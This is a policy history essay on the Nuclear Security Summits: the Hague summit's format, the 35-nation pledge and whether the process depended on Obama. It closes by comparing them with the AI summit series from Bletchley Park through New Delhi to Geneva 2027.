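When someone suggested a gift basket, De Klerk first considered how to include the idea in the communiqué. He let it become a group pledge only if some governments clearly could not accept it. He reasoned that a chairman represents all the participants and should get as much as possible into their shared text.

The order matters because gift baskets can weaken a communiqué. If supporters of a strong measure can go straight to a group of like-minded countries, they have less reason to argue for it with everyone else. De Klerk's rule made them try to persuade everyone first, but let them fall back on a gift basket if they failed.

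But it could not make governments agree. Davenport and Horner asked him about the phrase "technically and economically feasible", which gave governments a way out of promises to convert reactors. He replied that he had a lot of "customers who insist on that phrase" and that it is difficult to argue against feasibility. According to Choubey, even countries thought to support important proposals too often stayed silent in the preparatory meetings because their staff had changed.

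The Dutch did get some new substance into the text. The leaders endorsed the idea that governments can build confidence in their security without disclosing secrets. Choubey calls this a "tectonic shift in international norms", but she helped lead the NTI dialogue that had promoted the idea. The leaders also encouraged states, for the first time, to keep their stocks of separated plutonium to a minimum "consistent with national requirements". Choubey points out that a country that uses plutonium in its civilian programme could read this literally and change nothing.

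### A war game for fifty leaders

The Dutch changed the format most visibly on the first day of the summit, when the leaders took part in an exercise about nuclear terrorism. The exercise featured a fictional country called Brinia, according to *World leaders play nuclear wargame at summit in The Hague*, a Reuters report in The National. NBC News' *When War Games Meets a Model UN* (2014) describes the exercise most fully, drawing on an interview with Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the White House official who sat beside Obama.

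The leaders watched four three-minute videos. In the first, an actor playing each leader's intelligence chief described a terrorist network that wanted to attack the international financial system with a nuclear device. In the next two, the leaders learned that the network had stolen radioactive material, though not HEU, from a country that guarded it poorly. After each video, the leaders answered multiple-choice questions on touch screens about what they would do at home and with other countries. The screens then showed the results without names, and the leaders discussed them. In the last video, the authorities stopped the terrorists before they could build a dirty bomb.

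The Independent's *War games in The Hague* joked that the leaders had averted disaster by choosing the correct answers. Sherwood-Randall said that any of the answers could be right, depending on a country's size and history. The ending was probably the same whatever they chose, since the videos were made in advance. The exercise was meant to start a discussion, and anonymous answers made it easier for a leader to admit uncertainty in front of fifty others.

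Sherwood-Randall said the exercise was meant to encourage more countries to hold drills and keep better inventories of their material, including radioactive sources in hospitals. Without an accurate inventory, a government will not notice when material goes missing. The plot involved radioactive sources, a subject South Korea had helped add to the summit agenda two years earlier.

Reports disagree about whose idea the exercise was and how leaders received it. Fox News (2015), relying on the Telegraph, reported that Obama helped plan it. The Jerusalem Post, also relying on the Telegraph, reported that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had "grumbled" about having to play. Afterwards she called it "a new, helpful experience".

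There is better evidence that the idea was mainly Dutch. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said he had wanted an interactive element in the conference, and NBC News described the scenario as Dutch-created. At the close of the summit, Obama warned that his own team might not be "as creative and imaginative as Mark and his team" (White House, *President Obama Speaks at the Nuclear Security Summit*, 2014). People don't usually speak of their own projects this way, though American officials may well have helped with it.

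Gill writes that Rutte had "a decisive impact on interactivity among the leaders" and that the exercise strengthened their emotional connection with the subject. Gill took part in the process and was well placed to see how the leaders behaved, but it is much harder to show that the exercise led any government to run a drill or count its hospital sources. However, in the White House's *Remarks by President Obama and Prime Minister Rutte at Opening Session* (2016), Rutte said that the last summit, in Washington, would use the scenario method again.

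### The 35-nation pledge

The main product of the Hague summit outside the communiqué was a group pledge, formally titled Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, to put the IAEA's security recommendations into practice. The countries that joined promised to meet or exceed the aims of the IAEA guidance through their own regulations. They also promised to assess their own systems, host regular peer reviews, act on the results and make sure the people responsible for security were competent.

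This came close to the common standard that the leaders had not adopted in 2010. The IAEA recommendations are not binding on states, so the sponsors tried, as De Klerk put it, "to build a group of countries" that would commit themselves.

The group included four countries with nuclear weapons: France, Israel, Britain and the United States. China did not join at first, which Choubey thinks may have been for bureaucratic reasons. It had joined by the opening of the 2016 summit, when Rutte counted 37 members.

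Argentina, India and Russia opposed group initiatives in principle because they wanted the summits to work by consensus. Choubey found this unconvincing, since most such initiatives do not concern every country, and suspected that the three were trying to avoid binding commitments. They did have some reason for concern, because a standard adopted by two thirds of the participants can become the expected one, and other governments then have to explain why they have not adopted it. India nonetheless joined such an initiative in 2016.

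The Dutch shared the success of the pledge with other countries. De Klerk first described it as an initiative on which "we worked closely with the United States", and later mentioned South Korea and others. Its three sponsors were the three countries that hosted the summits. Gill lists several areas in which the Dutch went beyond the agreements reached in Washington and Seoul, and adds that they did so "in concert with the U.S." A host can achieve more when Washington agrees with it, but such cases provide little evidence of what it could do against American wishes.

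### Berlin and the next summit

The future of the series is a better test, because the Dutch sherpa and Washington disagreed about it. At the Asan Institute discussion in February 2013, De Klerk argued that The Hague should be the last summit. He thought the work should move into regular bodies such as the IAEA, which had technical experts and were open to more countries. Samore, who had just left the White House, recommended a fourth summit in 2016. De Klerk asked for an early decision because it would greatly affect how the Dutch structured their meeting.

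Obama decided the matter four months later, announcing in a speech in Berlin on 19 June 2013 that the United States would host another summit in 2016. De Klerk told Davenport and Horner that his team had known in advance. He said the announcement had "hardly" affected the preparations and that the Dutch and the Americans had agreed on the motto "Full steam ahead to The Hague".

This is hard to reconcile with what he had said in February. He may have meant only that the practical work went on as before, and a host working closely with the Americans had little reason to complain in public. But having a fourth summit did change what the third could leave unfinished. By October, De Klerk accepted that the amended physical protection convention would not enter into force in time for The Hague and would have to be among the results for 2016. Slow ratification caused the delay, but without Obama's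 announcement the Dutch would have had no later summit to defer this goal to.

De Klerk did get part of what he wanted. On the second afternoon in The Hague, the leaders discussed what the next meeting should be. Obama summed up their view as a "transition summit" that leaders would still attend but that would shift the work towards ministers, technical experts and permanent organizations. This was close to De Klerk's plan, but two years later than he had proposed. The Dutch could let leaders discuss how the series should end, but Obama had already decided when it would end.

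### Military material

Washington was one of the obstacles to addressing military material. De Klerk told Davenport and Horner that he would be "very happy" if the summit paid it some attention. He wanted a modest statement that countries protected their military stocks at least as well as their civilian ones. He argued that ordinary principles of physical protection also apply to the large share of military material that is not in weapons.

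He saw no reason to exclude military reactors from the preference for low-enriched fuel, but when the interviewers asked whether he meant submarines, he declined to specify. How much the summit could say, "if anything at all", would depend mainly on the countries that owned the material. A week before the summit, Rutte told the public in Open Nieuwsbank's *Prime Minister Rutte on the NSS 2014 in The Hague* (2014) that the meeting was "not about the nuclear weapons that countries have".

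The limited progress on military material came from the states that owned it. In its progress report for The Hague, the United States described how it protected this material and said it took the IAEA's guidance into account. Russia reported that it protected all its nuclear material at least to the levels in that guidance. These statements come close to what De Klerk had asked for, but each government chose its own words and nobody could check the claims. At the 2016 summit, Obama released a more detailed account of American military security measures and the first public inventory of the country's HEU in a decade. No host could have obtained either document without his agreement.

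### How much freedom Washington left

| Power | Seoul, 2012 | The Hague, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding subjects | Added radioactive sources and, in a narrow form, the link with safety | Gave more weight to industry and to sharing information, but could do little on military material |
| Setting the format | Six more countries, first gift baskets and progress reports | Scenario exercise, earlier conclusions from industry |
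| Steering the text | Wrote the draft and shared the chair with the United States; weaker verbs than in 2010 | Tried each idea in the communiqué first; the usual qualifiers remained |
| Fixing the next meeting | Obama asked the Netherlands to host | The sherpa wanted no further summit; Obama announced one |

*Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, a CSIS article by a researcher who interviewed diplomats and officials, suggests that Washington gave the hosts of 2012 and 2014 too little autonomy. It adds that fewer countries might have seen the summits as an exclusive American project if the hosts had had more. The article gives no example of a decision that American officials took away from a host, but the record offers some support for this view. Samore co-chaired the Helsinki meeting. Obama chose the third host and announced the fourth summit, and his four-year goal was one of the five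 principles for the Seoul text. Holgate, the American sous-sherpa, still describes the summits as an initiative that she led from 2010 to 2016.

The hosts nevertheless changed both the content and the form of the summits. The clearest evidence is the few known disagreements with Washington. South Korea got radioactive sources onto the agenda despite earlier American resistance, helped by Germany and the shock of Fukushima. South Korea and the United States compromised on nuclear safety, while the American view prevailed on whether to hold a fourth summit. Washington therefore had much more control over whether the summits continued than over what happened at each one. The many Dutch successes are weaker evidence of the hosts' influence, because American officials mostly wanted the same things.

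More autonomy for the hosts would probably not have satisfied the critics. The non-aligned countries wanted the summits to address disarmament and the stocks of the nuclear-armed states. Kim Bong-hyun said his team chose to focus on civilian material to keep expectations realistic, and he turned down the non-aligned countries' requests himself. De Klerk was more sympathetic on military material, but he needed the consent of every country that owned it. A host completely independent of Washington would still have needed Russia, India and some fifty other governments to agree to its text.

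## Did the process depend on Obama?

The Nuclear Security Summits may have depended on Obama for their start, their attendance, their content or their survival. These are separate claims, and the full argument that the process depended on him needs all four:

1. **Start.** Without Obama, leaders would not have begun a series of meetings on nuclear security.
2. **Attendance.** Most leaders came because of him, since few of them saw nuclear terrorism as an urgent threat.
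3. **Content.** His government decided what the leaders discussed and agreed.
4. **Survival.** When he left office, the meetings stopped and the work lost momentum because nobody took his place.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a process may need a champion to start and then continue without one. Each claim also has a weaker version, in which the process needed a committed American president but not Obama in particular.

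The only series of Nuclear Security Summits took place under Obama, so it cannot show how much governments would have done without him. It does show that a leader with his advantages could get some fifty governments to meet and act. A single topic that reached the agenda against American wishes is also enough to show that Washington did not decide everything. The closest comparisons are a 1996 summit that had no champion, a partnership that officials ran without their leaders, and the years since Obama left office. Each differs from the 2010–2016 summits in several ways, so these comparisons can make a claim about Obama's importance more or less likely but cannot settle it.

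### The 1996 summit in Moscow

Leaders had met about nuclear security thirteen years before the Prague speech. The G7 leaders joined President Boris Yeltsin in Moscow on 19 and 20 April 1996 for a summit co-chaired by France and Russia (IAEA, *Text of the Moscow Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration*, 1996). *A Summit Scant Remembered* (Gottemoeller, 2006) gives two reasons for the meeting. Yeltsin faced an election that year, and the other leaders wanted him to win. They also feared that thieves would take nuclear material from Russian sites, where scientists were going unpaid and some facilities had no electricity.

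In the G7's *Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996), the leaders promised to work together "at this summit and beyond". Loukianova notes that they emphasised US–Russian cooperation to secure military material, a subject the later summits mostly avoided. But they launched no programmes, set no deadlines and offered no new money. Gottemoeller calls the meeting a bit of a "nothing-burger", and no series of summits followed.

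The 1996 Moscow meeting seems to support the view that a series needs a champion, but the comparison is imperfect. The leaders of rich countries met on the same subject and promised to continue, and none of them made it a personal cause. But they already met every year, and Russia soon joined them to form the G8, so they had no need for a separate series. In 2002 they used their regular summit, in Canada, to launch the $20 billion Global Partnership, which Gottemoeller traces back to Moscow. She also credits the 1996 meeting with getting Yeltsin to accept that Russia's security problems were serious. By 1998 the two governments had signed an agreement on protecting nuclear material.

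Nuclear security therefore stayed on the agenda without a leader to champion it, but progress was slow. Funding came six years after the Moscow summit, whereas about 30 governments arrived in Washington in 2010 with pledges. Obama also appears to have been the first leader to propose a meeting much larger than the G8.

### A partnership without leaders

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism shows how much officials could do by themselves. The United States and Russia co-chaired it from 2006. Ford (2019), speaking as US assistant secretary of state in *Nuclear Security*, puts its membership at 89 countries, far more than ever attended a summit.

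A broad partnership could evidently operate without a champion or a meeting of presidents. The Global Initiative mostly ran workshops and exercises, which officials can arrange without their leaders. It had no deadline comparable to a summit date, so it offered little help with projects awaiting leaders' approval. It could replace part of the summits' work, but probably not the part that produced the house gifts.

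Even the decision to hold more than one summit was not Obama's alone. Fitzpatrick and Pandza (2012), in *Maintaining High-Level Focus on Nuclear Security*, write that the organizers first thought of the Washington meeting as a single event. When Obama visited Moscow in the summer of 2009, President Medvedev offered to host a second one. Medvedev had 2011 in mind, but the White House wanted a two-year gap, and Russian officials could not commit to 2012, a presidential election year in Russia. This account is hard to reconcile with Obama's campaign fact sheet, which had promised summits "regularly thereafter", although in his Prague speech he mentioned only one. It does suggest that at least one other leader was willing to continue the summits.

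Another possible cause, according to Sethi, is that Washington and Moscow agreed about nuclear terrorism in those years and their leaders got on fairly well. She compares this with the 1960s, when American and Soviet agreement made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. The summits probably could not have started in the form they took without good relations, but good relations were not enough, because Bush and Putin had also agreed about the danger at Bratislava in 2005 and did not call a summit.

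The case that Obama was needed is strong for the first summit and weaker for the second. Another president might have done the same, though several had the chance and did not take it.

### Why leaders came

Holgate admits in *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration* that many governments came to the summits to meet Obama, which is the most direct evidence on attendance. Holgate also admits that the summits "papered over" the lack of a common view of the threat.

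When Holgate later represented the United States in Vienna, she found that the disagreement was roughly between north and south. Washington and most northern governments ranked nuclear terrorism among the greatest dangers. Many other governments saw the weapons that states already had as the larger threat. Their frustration grew after the United States and Russia signed New START, a 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, but then failed to negotiate further cuts.

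Other witnesses describe the same split. Fitzpatrick and Pandza report that Chinese participants at a workshop in October 2011 argued that the Seoul summit should also cover nuclear safety and the spread of weapons. Non-aligned countries had objected when the British Cabinet Office suggested making nuclear security a "fourth pillar" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They feared that this would overshadow disarmament and their access to nuclear technology, and bring new duties. Tobey cites a survey by Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell, published in 2014, in which security officials in many countries still considered nuclear theft or sabotage implausible. Their leaders were probably no more worried, since these officials were specialists.

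If most leaders did not fear nuclear terrorism, the chance to meet Obama may have drawn them. Some officials told Fitzpatrick and Pandza privately that they could justify the summits at home only as a way for their leader to spend time with him. Fitzpatrick and Pandza also repeated rumours that some governments had made pledges in return for such a meeting. They wrote this six years before Holgate's interview and worked at a London institute, so their account is useful support for hers. They predicted that the attraction would fade as Obama became a familiar figure.

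Attendance by leaders did not fall by much. Findlay (2014) calculates in *Beyond Nuclear Summitry* that a head of state or government represented 81% of the invited countries at both Washington in 2010 and Seoul in 2012. He also quotes Tobey's finding that the number of representatives below that rank rose by half between the two summits. These figures conflict. Nine delegations had a junior head in 2010, so an increase of half would mean 13 or 14 in 2012, and leaders would have headed about 75% of the delegations. Even that would be a modest decline for a second meeting on the same narrow subject. By Obama's count, more than 50 leaders came in 2016, including the heads of international organizations.

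Obama attended every summit, so nobody knows how many leaders would have come without him, or to meet a different American president. His popularity was not always enough, since the prime ministers of Britain and Israel both stayed away in 2010.

Belarus suggests that once the summits had become exclusive, attending them was attractive in itself. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, agreed to give up the country's HEU on the understanding that he would be invited to Seoul. He had shipped out 84 kg when the deal collapsed in August 2011, after the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions over his repression of protests. About 100 kg remained in Belarus. Lukashenko was on bad terms with Washington, so he probably wanted the recognition that came with a seat among fifty leaders more than he wanted time with Obama.

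Obama's presence probably explains much of the early attendance, but it did not convince the other leaders that he was right about the threat of nuclear terrorism. Governments that attended to meet him had less reason to continue the work after he left office.

### How much of the content was American

The hosts in Seoul and The Hague had already shown that Washington did not decide everything, most clearly when South Korea put radioactive sources on the agenda. The third premise is therefore false as stated. A weaker version is more plausible, because the American team was good at keeping subjects off the agenda. According to Findlay, Obama personally asked Egypt's foreign minister in 2010 not to raise a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Sethi thinks the summits' narrow focus helped them succeed.

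Findlay writes that American officials also helped South Korea, the host, draft the Seoul documents.

Close association with Washington did not always help a proposal, as the early history of the "assurances" idea shows. The United States had proposed something similar in 1998, for the amendment to the physical protection convention. It raised the idea again in the sherpa meetings before the first two summits, and other governments generally rejected it. Then Australia's prime minister, Julia Gillard, surprised the Seoul summit by proposing it in her speech, though the sherpas had not agreed on it. The 35-nation pledge in The Hague followed two years later. Gillard's speech may not have caused the pledge, but the idea did better once other countries took it up than it had as an American proposal.

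### A series that was meant to end

The organizers never meant the summits to be permanent, so their ending in the last year of Obama's presidency does not prove that they could not survive without him. Tobey calls the meetings "both regular and finite", a combination he considers unusual. Early in 2012, US officials expected the 2014 summit to be the last, and several governments wanted to stop then because the four-year effort would be ending.

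Obama's decision to host a fourth summit in 2016 extended the series by two years, so in that sense its survival depended on him. The absence of a fifth summit is not evidence of that dependence. In their 2016 communiqué, the leaders said only that the process was ending "in this format". At his closing news conference, Obama joked to the people of Washington that he would not hold another such summit in the next six years.

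A process tied to one president also gave other governments a reason to delay. In 2014 Findlay described a widespread sense that the project would "wither" if the United States lost interest. A government facing an expensive decision could accept some criticism and wait for the summits to end. Summit dates pushed officials to act, but they would lose that effect once everyone knew which summit was the last.

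Summit fatigue would have threatened the series under any president. Fitzpatrick and Pandza report complaints about it before the second summit. Preparations took money and leaders' time, many officials struggled to explain why a president should deal with this subject, and each meeting needed a new purpose. The Dutch met similar reluctance while preparing the third. Findlay notes that the G20 had the same problem, so the cause cannot be specific to Obama or to nuclear security. But governments that had come mainly to see Obama probably tired of the subject sooner than those that feared a nuclear attack.

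The supply of easy projects was also running out. The main US removal programme had a target of 5,244 kg and, according to Findlay, planned to have removed all but 16% of it by October 2014. The remaining work included training, peer review and work with industry, which matter but give a president little to announce. Progress slowed after 2014, while Obama was still in office and planning a summit, so his departure cannot explain the slowdown. The slowdown is the best reason to doubt that another champion could have kept up the earlier pace.

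### Russia's absence

Russia attended the Hague summit in March 2014, the month it annexed Crimea. By November it had told the United States it would not attend the 2016 summit. Its foreign ministry complained that the organizers suppressed disagreement about how to run the meeting and interfered in the work of bodies such as the IAEA. It also said the summits' political agenda "has been exhausted".

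Holgate attributes Russia's absence to the conflict over Ukraine. Tobey agrees that the conflict and the sanctions that followed very likely played a part, but he adds that the summits were so closely identified with Obama that his poor relationship with Putin may also have kept Putin away. Obama's appeal, in Tobey's words, was "an asset at the outset" and "became a liability in the end".

Tobey's suggestion is hard to test, but later events offer some evidence. If Putin's dislike of Obama had been the main problem, Russian cooperation should have recovered after Obama left office in January 2017, but it did not. In 2018 Holgate said that Russian diplomats in Vienna were working to undermine the IAEA's secretariat as well as its nuclear security work. But if Ukraine had been the whole explanation, Russia should have left the Global Initiative too. It stayed, and by December 2019 the members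 had confirmed Russia and the United States as co-chairs for a third consecutive four-year term. Ford called this a rare bright spot in the relationship.

Who led a forum seems to have mattered somewhat, apart from how well the two governments got on. This supports the case for more diverse leadership that a researcher made for CSIS in 2018. While Obama was popular, governments with little interest in nuclear security brought gifts and lined up for photographs, but any quarrel with Washington could also damage the summits. Cuba and Iran, which had long disputes with the United States, were vocal critics. The researcher argues that if countries outside the American alliance system had led some of the work, more governments would have felt it was theirs, and a dispute with one leader would have done less harm.

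The Global Initiative only partly supports this. It required much less of Russia than a summit did and gave Russia equal status with the United States. But Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, reports that it has stopped work because the two countries could no longer lead it together, and that a new forum without their joint chairmanship has replaced it. A partnership that needs two rivals to cooperate can fail when either one withdraws. The summits, by contrast, could still meet in 2016 without Russia, the world's largest holder of nuclear material, because Russia was a participant and not a co-chair.

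Washington had also tried to share the role by offering Russia the second summit. It might have done more to include countries that were neither allies nor rivals, such as Brazil or Indonesia, but the CSIS researcher does not show that any of them wanted to host.

### The Contact Group

Soon after the last summit, CISSM's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* asked whether the summits would prove to be a "high-water mark". The years since are the best available test of the fourth premise. If the process depended on a champion, the bodies that inherited it should have weakened after 2016 even though their members and tasks stayed much the same.

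The Nuclear Security Contact Group was the most direct successor, since it was meant to keep the sherpas together. Tobey counts 40 founding countries, but the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016) lists 39, along with Interpol and the United Nations. Thirteen of the 52 countries at the summit did not sign, including Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Members agreed to send a senior official to an annual meeting alongside the IAEA's General Conference. They would check whether governments had kept their pledges, look out for new problems and, if they saw a need, recommend another summit to their leaders.

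The group grew a little at first. In October 2016 Canada sent the group's principles to the IAEA so that other countries could sign up. Letters published by the IAEA show that Slovenia joined in 2017 and Malaysia in 2018, and Qatar followed later in 2018. Slovenia and Qatar had never attended a summit, so the group appealed to some countries beyond the original guests. Hungary later took over as chair. Its ambassador, György Molnár, described the group to other diplomats as a "high-level diplomatic forum", according to *Ambassador György Molnár Chair of the Nuclear Security Contact Group*, published by the Permanent Mission of Hungary to the UN.

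The group had trouble staying at that level. Ford, an assistant secretary of state, spoke for the United States at its Vienna meeting in September 2018. His *Nuclear Security Challenges and Opportunities* (Ford 2018) mentions that the lead role on the issue had moved within the US government since the previous meeting. A year later he said that progress had been slower than he had hoped, and that members could be too ready to treat attendance as proof of commitment. But he credited the group with helping to win a gradual increase in the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear security, and with an informal paper on what members should do next.

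Ford had criticised the summits before he joined the Trump administration, arguing that they let countries such as Belarus demand more in return for giving up their uranium. He therefore had little reason to exaggerate how much the end of the summits had weakened the Contact Group, which makes his disappointment with the group more convincing.

The group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026). Holgate called the group "moribund" in 2025. There has been no Nuclear Security Summit since 2016.

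### The IAEA conferences

The leaders had also hoped that the IAEA's ministerial conferences would carry on their work. The agency held the first in 2013, and others in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The conferences are open to all IAEA members, which removed one complaint about the summits but brought in governments that resented them. In December 2016, countries that had never been invited to a summit refused to build on what the leaders had agreed, according to the CSIS researcher. Diplomats from summit countries learned to avoid mentioning the summits in their proposals.

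More ministers attended the IAEA's nuclear security conference in 2020 than in 2016, without Obama or any other champion, which is some evidence against the fourth premise. In 2024 ministerial attendance fell, and for the first time the governments could not agree on a declaration. Holgate blames countries that have long opposed a strong IAEA role in nuclear security and have become more aggressive.

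Holgate was then the American ambassador to the IAEA for the second time. The official who had done most to organize the summits was in Vienna, with her experience and contacts, but no leader was making the subject a personal priority and governments had no summit to prepare for. Her presence was not enough, but this is only suggestive because she also faced a much larger membership, a strict habit of consensus and Russia's war in Ukraine.

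Neakrase notes that more than 70 countries later supported a statement by the conference's co-presidents, and at least 25 endorsed each of two new joint statements on nuclear energy and security. These statements resemble the gift baskets and suggest that a large group of governments would still cooperate when consensus failed, even without a leader like Obama to encourage them.

### American policy after Obama

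Ford set out the first Trump administration's policy in 2019, comparing summit pledges to New Year's resolutions to go to the gym, which people give up after a few weeks. He wanted governments to make good security an ordinary habit, or "nothing special". The United States stayed active in the Contact Group, but Sethi judged in 2020 that nuclear security was not among the administration's top priorities and that the routine Ford wanted had yet to develop.

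The United States was more active under President Joe Biden, though he did not revive the leaders' meetings. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, it sent the IAEA a joint proposal for further review conferences of the amended physical protection convention, and a majority of the parties asked for one. At the review conference that spring, the parties agreed by consensus on a substantive final document. The next conference is due in 2027. The United States and Belgium also led work on insider threats, which brought participants from more than 50 countries to a symposium in 2024.

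Holgate wrote in June 2025 that budgets for international cooperation, which were already declining, went into "a nosedive" in Donald Trump's second term. The administration was cutting programmes and staff and considering abolishing some of the organizations involved. Holgate had worked for Trump's predecessors and is a critic of these changes, but spending had begun to fall under a president she served.

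### What declined, and when

By most measures, nuclear security has received less attention since the summits ended. Neakrase writes that fifteen countries gave up their civilian weapons-usable material during the summit years and only two have done so since 2016. Holgate reports that most of the eleven joint pledges that governments took from the summits to the IAEA are dormant. The agency carried out three peer reviews in 2024, down from five or six annually before the pandemic. The Global Partnership has turned mainly to chemical and biological threats.

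Some of this decline would have happened under any leader. The countries that still have civilian HEU are the ones that refused to give it up or faced technical obstacles, so the fall from fifteen to two is weak evidence that the process depended on Obama. The pandemic disrupted international work and drew money towards biological threats, and the war in Ukraine deepened divisions at the IAEA, but both came too late to explain the whole decline. Ford had complained of slow progress in the Contact Group before the pandemic began, and NTI's index had recorded a loss of momentum by July 2020.

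Technical cooperation and treaties have held up better than leaders' attention. South Africa, which had resisted American requests throughout the summits, ratified the amended convention in 2024. NTI's informal dialogue has outlasted the official process it contributed to, and NTI's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm* describes a meeting in Ethiopia with people from 22 countries.

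In The Foreign Service Journal in 2026, ten years after the last summit, Holgate wrote that many of the summits' achievements were irreversible. Uranium that has been removed from a country, for example, stays out even if a president loses interest. But she found that attention had "undeniably waned" and that the division between north and south, which might have narrowed slightly during the summits, had widened again. Some non-aligned governments still believed they were doing the West a favour by improving nuclear security. Attempts to have countries bring concrete pledges to the IAEA, as they had to the summits, had failed.

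The fourth premise is therefore partly right. The material gains and much of the expert cooperation continued after Obama left office, but the involvement of leaders did not. That involvement need not have depended on him personally, since Trump or Biden could have called a summit, or another government could have offered to host one. In 2025 Holgate wrote that progress was "not inherently dependent on U.S. leadership", but that efforts to find other leaders and more money had met with limited success. She added that one former summit host had explicitly said its focus on nuclear security was over. She does not name the country, but the context points to South Korea or the Netherlands, the only hosts other than the United States.

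## The AI summits: a new host and new priorities each time

In November 2023 governments began a series of summits on another dangerous technology, artificial intelligence. By early 2026 they had met in four countries, and no leader had stayed with the series throughout, as Obama did with the nuclear security summits. The AI summits therefore offer some evidence of what happens to a summit series when no leader supports it from start to finish.

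Nuclear security and AI differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Governments own or license nearly all weapons-usable uranium, while private companies build the most capable AI systems. Hardly any government wants more of the uranium, but almost every government wants more AI in its economy, so the host of an AI summit has a reason to promote the technology as well as to guard against it.

### How a country becomes host

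*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting, uses "rotation" for a system in which core members take turns hosting on a fixed schedule. The AI summits have a looser arrangement, in which a government volunteers to host, works with the current host, and has its offer confirmed at the next summit.

The Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, said in June 2025 that it wanted to host the 2027 summit and told two departments to start preparing with India, the 2026 host (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By January 2026 it had secured the money but was leaving the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Three weeks later, President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host. The United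 Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). No leader in this account recruited a host, as Obama did when he telephoned Lee Myung-bak or asked the Dutch to take over.

An AI summit host also has more freedom than South Korea or the Netherlands had, because those two could add topics to nuclear security but could not replace it. Each AI host has chosen the themes, most of the guests and a new name for the event: the AI Safety Summit, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

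The host also writes the first draft of the declaration. A Council of the EU document reproduces a draft of the New Delhi text with a blank for the number of countries. The draft's opening passage is almost identical to the adopted version, so India had the same drafting advantage that the Americans had in 2010.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Meeting | Host leader | In charge of preparation | Principal text | Who held back |
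|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's representatives | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol, with Sunak | The South Korean and British governments jointly | Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron, with Narendra Modi | Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: 58 countries | United States, Britain |
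| New Delhi, February 2026 | Narendra Modi | The electronics and IT ministry under Ashwini Vaishnaw | New Delhi Declaration: 90 countries and two organizations | No leading AI power |

Sunak's government called the first meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. Clifford was a technology investor, but Black had been Britain's G7 and G20 sherpa, so the preparations drew on the same tradition as the nuclear summits. The declaration came out on the opening day with the support of both the United States and China (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023), so officials had evidently settled the text beforehand.

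A smaller group, which did not include China, met on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten AI developers, and it backed cooperation between governments and companies on testing new models.

The British stayed on as co-hosts of the Seoul meeting, much as Samore had shared the chair with Kim Bong-hyun. Yoon and Sunak led a video session of leaders, and ministers met the next day. The organizers gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety as goals. China joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The meeting's best-known product was a set of voluntary safety commitments from companies.

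The Paris summit changed the subject much more. Velasco and colleagues describe tracks on topics such as the future of work, and innovation and culture, many of which had little to do with frontier models. In *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the columnist Olson pointed out that Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. She thought that dropping "Safety" from the summit's title had already signalled the change.

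China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Their reasons seem nearly opposite. A British spokesperson, quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A stronger text might have satisfied Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

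Modi's government built the New Delhi summit around a Sanskrit principle that it translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It divided the work into seven pillars, or "Chakras", including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. The declaration was widely expected on the Friday but came out late on the Saturday, endorsed by 88 countries and organizations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, so a few probably joined afterwards.

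### Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI "as a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government says it has kept this framework flexible so that it can adapt as the technology changes. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said Switzerland will also stress the participation of developing countries and rules that work in practice.

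The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its Delegate for the summit. She is to shape the summit's strategy, bring in senior participants and coordinate the work across government, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That covers much of a sherpa's job, but her appointment is for a single summit, whereas Holgate worked on all four nuclear summits. The foreign ministry's project leader, the diplomat Markus Reubi, helped run a planning workshop in Zurich in April, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

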